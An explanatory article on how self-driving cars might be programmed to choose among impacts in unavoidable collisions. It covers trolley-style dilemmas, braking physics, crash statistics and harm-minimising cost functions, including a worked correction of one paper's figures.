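# Ethical decision rules for self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions

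## What is an unavoidable collision, and why does the car need a rule for it?

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, is a car that drives without a human ready to take over. Its software steers, brakes and accelerates in response to sensor readings, and its main task is to avoid collisions. Occasionally a collision is unavoidable, usually because another road user has done something unexpected. The software still sends some command to the wheels and brakes, which affects who gets hurt and how badly. Since about 2014, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued over what principle should govern that command. Some have written their principles as algorithms and tested them in simulated crashes.

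A collision is unavoidable when every manoeuvre the car can still physically make ends in some impact. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 10 m ahead, and the brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. The square of the impact speed equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the braking rate times the distance: 400 − 2 × 5 × 10 = 300. The car therefore hits the obstacle at about 17.3 m/s (62 km/h), a little over half a second after braking begins. It would have needed 40 m to stop. Even if the brakes could slow it by 8 m/s every second, it would still hit the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s.

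A collision is unavoidable only if steering can't prevent it either. At 20 m/s the car covers the 10 m in half a second, and in that time a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² shifts it by roughly 0.6 m, about a third of its own width. That is only enough to miss an obstacle at the edge of the car's path. With 50 m of warning, the car could have avoided the same obstacle.

A collision is unavoidable when the car is in what the robotics researchers Fraichard and Asama call an "inevitable collision state", a state from which every possible future path runs into an obstacle. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014), one of the first papers on the subject, uses this idea. Software can check a planned path and avoid such states, but only as long as other road users behave roughly as it predicts. Goodall's example is an AV waiting at a red light, with queued vehicles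 on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with perfect sensors and instant reactions, the car could not get out of the way, although some manoeuvre might make the impact less severe. How often an AV would face a real choice between victims is a separate and disputed question.

### From sensors to steering

The classical design for driving software is a chain of modules. As *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the perception module detects and classifies objects, identifies the drivable area, and estimates the position and speed of everything around the car. The prediction module forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. The planning module uses those forecasts to generate a safe and comfortable trajectory, which is a path and the speeds along it. The control layer turns the trajectory into commands for the steering,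 throttle and brakes.

A moral decision rule, the part of the software that ranks the available manoeuvres and picks one, belongs in the planning module. A typical trajectory planner generates many candidate trajectories, scores each with a formula called a cost function, and selects the one with the lowest score. In ordinary driving, the score might rise with harsh braking, lost time or a narrow gap to the next car. In an unavoidable collision, every candidate includes an impact, so the planner has to rank the impacts. The rule can use only the information that earlier modules supply. In *Enter Technico*, an engineer's reply to philosophers and lawyers writing on AV policy, Hölzer (2025) points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them.

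Some cars have no separate planner. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) reports that industry has widely adopted the modular design, but that interest has grown in "end-to-end" systems, in which a single learned component replaces the chain of modules. One reason is that modules tuned separately can work poorly together. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with good planning. However, engineers find it much harder to see why an end-to-end system did what it did.

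It is also unclear where a moral rule would go in a fully learned system. The ranking of impacts comes out of the training examples and the training objective, and there may be no line of code in which a programmer could write "prefer this impact to that one". Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a neat two-way dilemma as input and return the permitted action, but holds that designers can still use moral theory to decide what to train and test for.

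### A decision made in advance

A human driver hardly decides anything in the half-second of the braking example. Goodall notes that the driver is under severe time pressure, has little experience of the car at the limits of its handling, and has a narrow field of view. Other people usually make allowances for this, so if the driver swerves the wrong way and kills someone, they may see the death as a tragedy but not as something the driver chose.

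Months or years before a crash, as Goodall notes, a programmer writes the logic that steers an AV into one impact instead of another. The programmer has time to consult others, run tests and consider who would bear the harm, and so lacks the driver's excuse of having to react at once. A driver's swerve also happens only once, whereas the same code runs in every car of a fleet, so writing it is more like setting a policy than reacting to an emergency. The programmer does not know who the victims will be, which leaves less room for favouritism but also no chance to notice a detail that would have changed a decent person's mind.

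Goodall illustrates the problem with a two-lane bridge on which an oncoming bus veers into the AV's lane. The AV can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself. It can hit the bus head-on, which he rates a moderate crash for two vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which avoids a crash if the bus driver corrects in time but is much more likely to cause a severe one. Better sensors would make the probabilities more accurate, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh a guaranteed moderate crash against a gamble on a severe one, and how much the people on the bus should count against the people in the car.

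Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, argue that programming a car only to brake hard and hold its lane is itself a policy. If the car hits a child in the road when it could have swerved into a wall, somebody has to be able to defend that result. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue that an autonomous vehicle will react in some way to an unavoidable accident, whether its makers programmed the reaction explicitly or it follows from the overall control setup. For example, a cost function that penalises damage to the car but not harm to people would assign a lower cost to hitting a cyclist than to hitting a truck, even though nobody wrote a rule about cyclists.

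None of this makes braking a bad policy, and Hölzer argues that it should be the default. He also describes how a car can treat people unequally before any rule applies. Sensors detect small objects less easily, which puts children at a disadvantage. Training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Developers who test only for average performance may not notice that detection is worse for people of a certain size or skin tone. Hölzer uses "discrimination" only for wrongful unequal treatment, and distinguishes physical limits, which engineers can only reduce, from bias in how they design, train or evaluate a system. He adds that a system tuned to minimise the total number of crashes could still shift danger from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists. He explains how these effects could arise but does not measure how large they are.

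### The trolley and the tunnel

Two imagined cases have framed most of the debate. The older one comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), in which the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is in its way. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases set one life against five, yet most people think that the driver should steer towards the one man and that the judge must not frame anybody.

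One explanation is the doctrine in Foot's title, under which a person may sometimes cause harm that he foresees but does not intend as either a goal or a means. The tram driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped, but the judge's plan requires his victim's death. Foot once found this explanation conclusive but came to prefer one based on the difference between negative duties (not to injure people) and positive duties (to help them). Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one person to help others, which the stricter duty forbids.

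In 1985 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, the version most people now know. It is a harder case for Foot because a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Thomson at first thought it permissible for the bystander to divert the trolley, but she gave up that view in 2008. Strictly, the "trolley problem" is the puzzle of why it seems permissible to kill one person to save several in some of these cases but not in others.

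The difference between driver and bystander also applies to cars. An AV that will hit one of two groups of people whatever it does is in the position of Foot's driver. Keeling describes a case in which the threat is instead a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The AV could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the AV would have to do so. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake instead, and concludes that the difference between killing people and letting them die also matters. The argument is hard to dismiss, though it depends on the reader agreeing with Keeling about the motorcyclist.

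The second case was written for self-driving cars. In *An ethical dilemma*, an article for the robotics site Robohub, Millar (2014) asks the reader to imagine riding in an AV on a single-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs across the road and trips in front of the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Counting lives doesn't settle the choice, because one person dies either way. The passenger may also have bought the car. Millar is mainly interested in who should decide. He compares the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine, which doctors normally leave to the patient, and argues that designers who make it for everyone are paternalistic.

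Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, points out that both cases stipulate the outcome of each action, whereas designers of real cars have to work with probabilities and with harms of unknown size. The cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility and treat everyone in danger as equally innocent, although in traffic one party has often caused the danger by driving recklessly. Keeling defends trolley cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas in physics. No real gas matches the description, but the ideal gas law still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related. This defence seems right up to a point, since trolley cases can help to identify which features of a crash matter morally, but they give little guidance on what to do when those features are uncertain.

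### Four moral theories

Researchers' algorithms draw mainly on four traditions. A scenario from Robinson and colleagues helps distinguish them. An AV is driving through an area with pedestrians when an oncoming human driver swerves into its lane. The AV brakes but cannot stop in time. It can stay in its lane and hit the swerving car head-on, steer into the opposite lane and risk hitting another oncoming car, or steer towards the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian.

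Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one with the best total outcome, counting everyone's welfare equally. A utilitarian would estimate how likely each person is to be hurt under each option, and how badly, and choose the option with the lowest total expected harm. The fact that one driver caused the emergency would matter only if it changed the consequences, for instance by encouraging other people to drive carelessly.

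Deontology is the view that some kinds of action are required or forbidden regardless of the total harm. A deontologist would look at what the car does to each person, including whether it breaks a traffic law or redirects the danger toward a pedestrian who was not at risk. Goodall warns that any list of such rules will be incomplete and that computers apply them literally. A car with a strict rule against injuring people might not brake sharply, because doing so can give its passengers whiplash.

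Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, holds that the right action is what a person with good character traits, such as fairness, courage and practical judgement, would do in the circumstances. A virtue ethicist would ask how a careful and considerate driver would respond to the swerving car, and how fast such a driver would have been going near pedestrians.

Rawlsian fairness is named after the political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair principles are the ones people would agree to without knowing which position in society they would occupy. For crashes, that means choosing a rule without knowing whether one will be the passenger, the other driver or the pedestrian. Leben, in *Ethics for Robots*, argues that this leads to the maximin rule, which makes the worst outcome for any one person as mild as possible. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a single person a 90% chance of dying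 and another gives three people a 40% chance each. A utilitarian picks the first, because it has 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.2. Someone following maximin picks the second, because nobody's risk exceeds 40%. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and Leben extended his argument to road accidents.

A theory of what makes an action right is different from a method for choosing one, a distinction Keeling takes from debates within utilitarianism. Someone can believe that only total welfare matters and still think that people do more good by acting on virtues such as gratitude and beneficence than by calculating. Similarly, if a car's estimates of harm are poor enough, software that calculates expected harm may injure more people than software that simply brakes, and a utilitarian would then have to prefer the software that brakes.

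## How often would a real car face such a choice, and could it act on it?

Many engineers regard the tram and tunnel dilemmas as a distraction from road safety, and some philosophers agree. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die") reports that in August 2026 David Twohig, a former engineer at the robotaxi company Waymo, called the trolley problem a myth, arguing that in theory a self-driving car never ends up where it cannot prevent the crash.

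Even a well-driven car can face an unavoidable collision. Goodall's car at the red light, with a truck coming up behind it, has nowhere to go. But good driving plausibly makes such situations rare. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that can slow by 8 m/s every second needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s but only about 6 m from 10 m/s. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, recommends that cars slow down in advance where lanes are narrow or corners sharp. If they also slow down beside parked vans, many dilemmas will never arise, though journeys will take longer.

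*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) summarises a further argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who calls extreme situations "a distraction". A dilemma requires an unavoidable collision and a car with enough control to choose what it hits. But a car with that much control could probably have avoided the collision, and one that cannot avoid it probably cannot make a controlled swerve either. The two conditions are in tension, but both can hold. A car sometimes needs less room to leave its lane than to stop in it, and if there is a person in each lane, it can choose which one to hit.

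### Brake or swerve?

Davnall argues that a car should almost always brake in a straight line, even when it will hit something whether or not it swerves. The argument covers properly serviced cars and obstacles that are not moving vehicles.

A car can change its motion only through its tyres. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily at rest against it, so static friction holds it there. Once the tyre slides, kinetic friction, which is weaker, replaces static friction. Davnall describes the maximum static friction as a budget that braking and steering share. A car that steers hard must brake less, or it will skid.

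A car that swerves cannot brake as hard. Suppose its tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, it is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a pedestrian is 20 m ahead. If it brakes fully in a straight line, the square of its impact speed is 400 − 2 × 8 × 20 = 80, so it hits the pedestrian at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h). If it uses 5 m/s² for steering, it has √(8² − 5²), or about 6.2 m/s², left for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. After 20 m it has moved almost 4 m sideways, roughly a lane, but is still travelling at about 12.3 m/s (44 km/h), so it would hit anyone standing there with nearly twice the energy of the straight-line impact.

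That difference matters a great deal to a pedestrian. Davnall cites research by Rosén and Sander, who found that the risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. A skid also stops other people from predicting where the car will go, and if the car spins, it may strike something side-on, where it protects its occupants least. Davnall cites a British study in which a driver whose speed changes by 30 mph in the impact has a 3% risk of death in a frontal crash and a 25% risk when struck from the side.

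Goodall seems to contradict this, writing that at highway speeds it is often more effective to combine braking with swerving. Both can be right, because stopping distance rises with the square of speed, while the distance a car needs to move a fixed amount sideways rises only in proportion to speed. With the same tyres, moving 2 m sideways takes about 0.7 seconds, which is 14 m of road at 20 m/s and 21 m at 30 m/s. Stopping from those speeds takes 25 m and 56 m. Above about 40 km/h, steering needs less room than braking, though this simple calculation ignores the time the car needs to start turning and to straighten up again. So a fast car may do better to swerve if there is a clear space beside it. In Davnall's case there is no clear space, and by swerving the car would exchange a slower impact for a faster one.

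Davnall accepts that the argument is weaker when other vehicles are involved. If a truck is heading straight for the car, braking does little to reduce the force of the impact, and mounting a low kerb might be safer. But braking still gives the truck driver more room to correct, and lets the car turn more sharply if it has to. In another of Davnall's examples, a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind. An emergency stop could cause a worse crash than driving into the harmless tarpaulin. Davnall concludes only that an emergency-stop policy is worth considering in such cases.

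Even for a single vehicle, swerving increases the impact speed but is not always the worse choice. The extra speed might be worth accepting if there were ten people ahead and one to the side. Davnall argues that the car could not know enough about the people to make that trade.

### What the car can know

The car's sensors see a crowd roughly side-on, so the people in front hide those behind. Davnall imagines three figures in the road and two on the pavement, with perhaps a third or fourth person standing behind the two. A car that swerved towards what looked like the smaller group might be swerving towards the larger one. Street cameras mounted higher up could improve the count, but only if every passing car could use their pictures, which would seriously intrude on privacy.

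Other facts in the dilemmas are harder still to detect. Davnall discusses an example in which the pedestrians in the road are drunk, but an illness can make someone stagger in the same way. Cameras also can't detect a criminal record. A car could get such information only from databases or from devices that people carry. It would have to collect the information constantly, from everyone nearby, because it could not run the searches in the second or two before a crash. Rich pedestrians might also pay to falsify their data. Age is more visible, but clothing and individual differences make it hard to judge. Frailty, which strongly affects how badly an impact hurts someone, is also hard to judge.

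Detection has improved since Davnall wrote in 2019, but Hölzer reported the same difficulties with age and counting in 2025. These difficulties seem close to decisive against any rule that ranks people by age, health or occupation. They are a weaker objection to a rule that counts people, because a car that cannot tell two people from three may still be able to tell one from twenty.

Even if a car counted the people around it perfectly, it could not know what would happen to them. A small change in the angle or speed of impact can greatly change an injury, and people may move before the impact. If schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, some may jump back into its path. They might also do so if it brakes in a straight line, but then its path is easier to predict and it will be going more slowly if it hits them. To be sure it could swerve safely across a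 verge, the car would also need to know about every hidden bump or ditch that might make it skid or roll.

### Crashes on real roads

Waymo publishes figures on how often its driverless cars crash. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles.

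| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that US law requires it to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its human benchmark uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and is adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction in the other two rows, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage. Slotkin (2026) notes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that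 analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

None of this directly measures how often a car has to choose between victims. Waymo sorts its crashes into 11 types, such as intersection, single-vehicle and pedestrian crashes, which describe the collision but not what else the car could have done. Nobody appears to have published a search of crash records for such choices in 2025 or 2026.

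The figures do give a rough upper limit on how often Waymo's cars faced a dilemma that ended in a serious injury. Any such crash should fall in the first row of the table, where the 95% reduction implies about three crashes. Average human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars therefore faced at most one such dilemma per 90 million miles, and perhaps none. Three crashes are too few to give a reliable rate, and the count leaves out dilemmas that ended without a serious injury. It is also of little use for estimating the rate on faster roads.

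About half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 180, were front-to-rear collisions. The published table does not show which vehicle was in front, but a car hit from behind will rarely have a choice between victims.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car did not involve a dilemma. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human safety operator hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona. The Tempe police later concluded that the collision had been "entirely avoidable", although their chief had initially described it as unavoidable.

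The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to Smart Cities Dive's account of the findings, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 43 mph (69 km/h), it was then more than 100 m away, roughly four times its stopping distance. But the software did not account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it kept changing its classification of her, so it could not predict her path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator, who was looking down.

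The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and the state's insufficient oversight of testing. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to findings quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News.

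To avoid hitting Herzberg, the car needed to recognise that something was about to cross its path, and then to brake. A rule for choosing between victims would not have helped. Other well-known crashes also began with failures of perception. Nyholm describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, which requires human supervision, failed to distinguish a white truck from the bright sky, and the driver died. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Krügel describes this case and points out that many AVs cannot reliably detect that they have been in a collision. These cases suggest that better perception and braking would save more people than a better rule for choosing victims, though they don't prove that dilemmas never happen.

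### Why rare cases might still matter

One reply to the sceptics is that even rare events happen often if people drive enough miles. Nyholm quotes Patrick Lin, one of the first philosophers to write about self-driving cars, who thought that the trolley problem "may now occur in the real world". Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* gives a numerical version of the argument, which it credits to Samuel Schwartz. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so a dilemma that arose once every 12 billion miles would still arise about 1,000 times a year.

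The rate of one dilemma per 12 billion miles is illustrative, not measured. Waymo reported in June 2026 that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace its fleet would meet such a dilemma about once in 58 years. At the ceiling of one per 90 million miles, it would meet two or three a year. There isn't yet enough evidence to tell where in this wide range the true rate lies. For comparison, *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives NHTSA's count of 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024. Even 1,000 dilemmas a year worldwide would be a small part of the problem. That is a good reason to spend most engineering effort on prevention, but it doesn't justify leaving the remaining cases to chance.

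A second reply is that cars already distribute risk in ordinary traffic. Krügel's example is a car's position within its lane, where a slight shift can make a collision less likely for one road user and more likely for another. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to pass closer to oncoming traffic. Any one trip may end without injury, but over millions of trips the choice affects who is hurt. Risk depends on both the probability of a collision and its severity, but Krügel adds that ethicists have concentrated on who gets hurt in a crash that is certain to happen, and engineers on making crashes less likely.

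This is a strong reason to think about the ethics of driving software, but it does little to defend trolley cases. Himmelreich similarly argues against them that the hard questions come from everyday situations such as crosswalks, and that a whole city or society has to agree on the answers. On this view, how fast a car should approach a crossing with a blocked view deserves more attention than the tunnel case.

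Keeling grants for the sake of argument that self-driving cars will never face such a case, but argues that this alone doesn't make the cases irrelevant. The sceptic must also assume that a case can matter to a car's design only if the car will encounter it. Keeling rejects that premise because people can use an imaginary case to test a principle they intend to apply to real ones.

Keeling applies this to de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that considering trolley dilemmas will not bring the improvements people expect from AVs. He agrees that the dilemmas won't make a car better at avoiding collisions, and compares the complaint to criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. But he reads the three as saying that only harm matters, and argues against this with cases such as the skidding motorcyclist.

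Nyholm makes the broader claim that comparing real crashes with trolley cases is bound to be useful, because either the two raise the same issues or people learn what matters in real crashes by working out how they differ. That is true, but the same argument would support comparing real crashes with almost anything.

The objection that real crashes are uncertain is harder to answer. Nyholm and Smids, in an earlier paper that Keeling discusses, hold that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which an action can lead to different outcomes depending on how the world turns out. The car needs a probability for each possibility and a value for each outcome. Trolley cases bear only on the values, but a designer has to settle those before calculating expected value. He is right that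 the values are needed either way. Yet two people who agree about the value of every outcome could still disagree about how much danger a car may impose on one pedestrian to make several others safer. Trolley cases cannot settle that disagreement, because everyone's fate in them is certain.

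## How is "minimise total harm" turned into an algorithm?

Goodall wrote the utilitarian rule as a short formula. For each manoeuvre, the software lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected harm = sum over all outcomes of (severity × probability)

For each possible manoeuvre, the car multiplies the severity of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the manoeuvre with the smallest sum. Goodall considered predicting the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically, and assigning severities the hardest part morally, because it puts death, injury and property damage on a single scale. When an impact is certain, the car only has to estimate its severity.

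### From impact speed to injury

The software starts with the manoeuvres the car can make and predicts the impact speed for each. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m from an obstacle, hits it at 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). Converting that speed into harm requires an injury-risk curve, a formula fitted to crash data that gives the probability of a certain injury at each speed.

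Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, use two such curves. The one for pedestrians comes from Rosén and Sander's study of 2,127 pedestrians in German accidents, where v is the impact speed in km/h:

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

The one for car occupants, from the traffic researcher Hans Joksch, uses the change in the car's velocity during the impact, Δv, in miles per hour:

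risk = (Δv / 71)^4

A car that hits a rigid barrier loses all its speed, while a car that hits a pedestrian loses almost none, so its occupants are in little danger. Under the formulas, a pedestrian hit at 62 km/h has a 22% risk, and an occupant of a car that hits a barrier at that speed has a 9% risk.

Suppose the car has two occupants and must hit either a barrier or two pedestrians. The total risk is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 for the barrier and 2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.43 for the pedestrians (totals calculated before rounding), so the car hits the barrier. Adding risks in this way makes sense only if both curves measure the same severity of injury, but Porav and Newman describe Joksch's formula as the risk of severe injury in one sentence and of fatal injury in another.

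In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) measure harm differently, by multiplying each person's change in velocity by a factor for how vulnerable that person is. They also collect the changes in velocity at which the chance of severe injury becomes high enough to matter, usually 10%. The threshold is 25 km/h for a pedestrian. For a car occupant, it is 28 km/h in a frontal crash, 38 km/h in a rear crash and 20 km/h when the impact is on the driver's side.

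Evans and colleagues note that the crash records come from only a few countries, that minor crashes often go unreported, and that investigators have to estimate collision speeds. The curves also leave out factors that affect injury, such as a pedestrian's age or the shape of the car's front. Because they average over past crashes, they may not accurately predict how badly the person in front of the car would be hurt.

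More recent methods estimate injury or crash severity fast enough for real-time use. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human injury-based safety decision of automated vehicles*, built an injury predictor from accumulated crash data. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, calculate expected severity when the other vehicle's position, heading and speed are uncertain. They cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, which lets the software distinguish a front-to-side collision from a rear-end one.

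Tolksdorf and colleagues base severity on kinetic energy multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses for each type of impact. In their demonstration, front-to-side collisions get the largest weight. For a head-on collision, their energy formula adds the squares of the two speeds, but the energy lost if the cars crumple together depends on the square of their combined speed, so the formula gives half the correct energy when both cars are travelling equally fast. A designer could correct for this with the weights, but would have to know about it.

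### Counting deaths or weighing injuries

The simplest rule counts the people who would die. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) criticise earlier research for framing the dilemmas this way and neglecting the risk of injury. Evans and colleagues put the threshold for severe injury to pedestrians at 25 km/h. At that speed, Rosén and Sander's curve puts the risk of death at just under 1%, so a car that counted only deaths would treat the impact as almost harmless.

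A rule that weighs injuries needs the probability of each degree of injury. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes a statistical model that estimates the risk of slight, serious and fatal injury to cyclists and pedestrians from the car's speed. Someone still has to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death. Suppose one manoeuvre gives a single person a 10% risk of dying, and another leaves three people with serious injuries but no risk of dying. A car that counts only deaths would choose the second manoeuvre, while one that counts a serious injury as more than a thirtieth of a death would choose the first.

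Porav and Newman compared a rule that adds up the risks from their two curves with an even cruder one that counts the people involved in a collision. They trained a driving program on each by reinforcement learning, penalising it for every bad outcome over many simulated trials. With half a second to impact at 20 m/s, the average risk to pedestrians was 1.1% for the program that added up risks, 2.5% for the one that counted people, and 5.4% for braking in a straight line. At 30 m/s, however, the program that counted people did slightly better (2.9% against 3.5%). Porav and Newman scored both programs with the same curves they had used to train the program that added up risks, which may explain part of its advantage at 20 m/s.

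### Two occupants against two pedestrians

*Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) gives a complete worked example of a harm-minimising rule. An AV with two occupants is travelling at 20 m/s towards a rigid barrier 10 m ahead. It can stay on course and hit the barrier, or steer away and hit two pedestrians. In both cases it brakes at 5 m/s² and collides at 17.32 m/s.

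Pickering and Burnham do not use injury probabilities. They measure harm to pedestrians by impact speed, and harm to occupants by how far the front of the car crumples. They treat the front as a spring, with a stiffness fitted to a detailed simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. If all the car's kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring, the crumple distance is the speed times the square root of mass over stiffness:

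17.32 × √(1,407 / 894,300) = 0.687 m

The car's designers allowed for 0.59 m. Beyond that, the structure starts to push into the passenger compartment.

To compare metres with metres per second, Pickering and Burnham place both on a scale of five severity bands, from E (mildest) to A (worst). They number the bands from 1 (E) to 5 (A) and weight each by the square of its number's factorial. Band A, for example, gets (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1)² = 14,400.

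| Band | Crumple distance (m) | Pedestrian impact speed (m/s) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.268 | 6.7 | 1 |
| D | 0.423 | 11.2 | 4 |
| C | 0.578 | 15.6 | 36 |
| B | 0.733 | 20.1 | 576 |
| A | 0.887 | 24.6 | 14,400 |

The steep weights are meant to make the car avoid the worst injuries. One person in band A counts as much as 25 people in band B or 400 in band C.

A value that falls between two bands belongs partly to each, and more to the nearer one. These shares, called memberships, add up to one. The cost formula is:

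cost = (upper band's weight × membership in it + lower band's weight × membership in it) × number of people

The pedestrians' impact speed of 17.32 m/s lies between C and B, with a membership of 0.6255 in C and 0.3745 in B. For two pedestrians, the cost is therefore:

(576 × 0.3745 + 36 × 0.6255) × 2 ≈ 476

Pickering and Burnham print 476.4 for the pedestrians and 390.2 for the barrier, so their car hits the barrier. But the figure for the barrier is wrong. They give the crumple distance a membership of 0.2946 in C and 0.7054 in B, which makes the cost:

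(576 × 0.7054 + 36 × 0.2946) × 2 ≈ 833.8

The printed figure results from swapping the two memberships:

(576 × 0.2946 + 36 × 0.7054) × 2 ≈ 390.2

The memberships are correct. A crumple distance of 0.687 m is less than 5 cm from band B's value and about 11 cm from band C's, so it belongs mostly to B. With the corrected cost, the car instead steers away from the barrier and into the two pedestrians.

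The swap affects other results too. At 20 m/s, the cost is 714.7 for three pedestrians and 952.9 for four. A car with two occupants would hit only one pedestrian and spare two or more under the printed figure, but would hit as many as three under the corrected one. The cost for a single occupant at 20 m/s contains the same mistake (264.4 instead of about 348), but this changes no decision. The figures for lower speeds are correct. Pickering and Burnham also use the wrong values in the totals that compare this rule with one that always stays on course.

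### How much the answer depends on the model

Even the corrected decision is sensitive to how far the car crumples. The two options would score the same if it crumpled by 0.636 m, only 5 cm less than predicted. Between bands C and B, each extra centimetre of crumpling adds about 70 points to the score for two occupants. In the crash test that Pickering and Burnham used to fit their spring, the car crumpled about 2 cm further than in the detailed simulation. An error of that size would not reverse the decision, but it would use up about two-fifths of the margin.

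A front about 17% stiffer would be enough to send the car back into the barrier, because less crumpling counts as safer in the model. But the occupants of a stiffer car would also stop more abruptly, which the formula leaves out.

The choice of bands matters more. Pickering and Burnham put a crash that uses up the crumple zone in the same band, C, as a pedestrian impact at about 15.7 m/s, and call this alignment crucial. By the injury-risk curves that Porav and Newman use, a pedestrian hit at that speed has a 14% risk of dying, while each occupant has a risk of about 4% when this car crumples by band C's distance. The model thus treats a 4% risk to an occupant as equal to a 14% risk to a pedestrian, which largely explains why it hits the pedestrians when the curves favour the barrier. The steep weights determine how many pedestrians the car will hit. With plain weights from 1 to 5, it would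 still hit a group of two, but not a group of three.

The first step, listing the possible manoeuvres, can also include turns that a real car couldn't make. Pickering and Burnham simulate a steering angle of 0.15 radians in a car with 2.55 m between its axles. At 20 m/s, that requires a sideways acceleration of about 24 m/s², three times what the tyres in the earlier examples could supply. Their model allows the turn because it leaves out friction. A real car this close to the barrier would hit it whichever rule it followed.

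Most of these faults can be corrected. Better crash data would also show whether the two band C injuries are equally likely to kill. But data can't determine whether 25 people in band B should count as much as one in band A. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* lists value-laden terms that need a technical definition, and weights like these show why those definitions matter.

### Ties and near-ties

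Adding up harm gives no answer when two totals are equal, as in the tunnel case, where one person dies either way. Goodall suggests a further safety measure for alternatives that lead to similar injuries, perhaps starting from the value-of-life estimates doctors use to choose transplant recipients. If the rules conflict or the right action is unclear, he would have the car brake and evade. Evans and colleagues break ties by choosing the option with the lowest expected harm to the AV, which favours its passengers.

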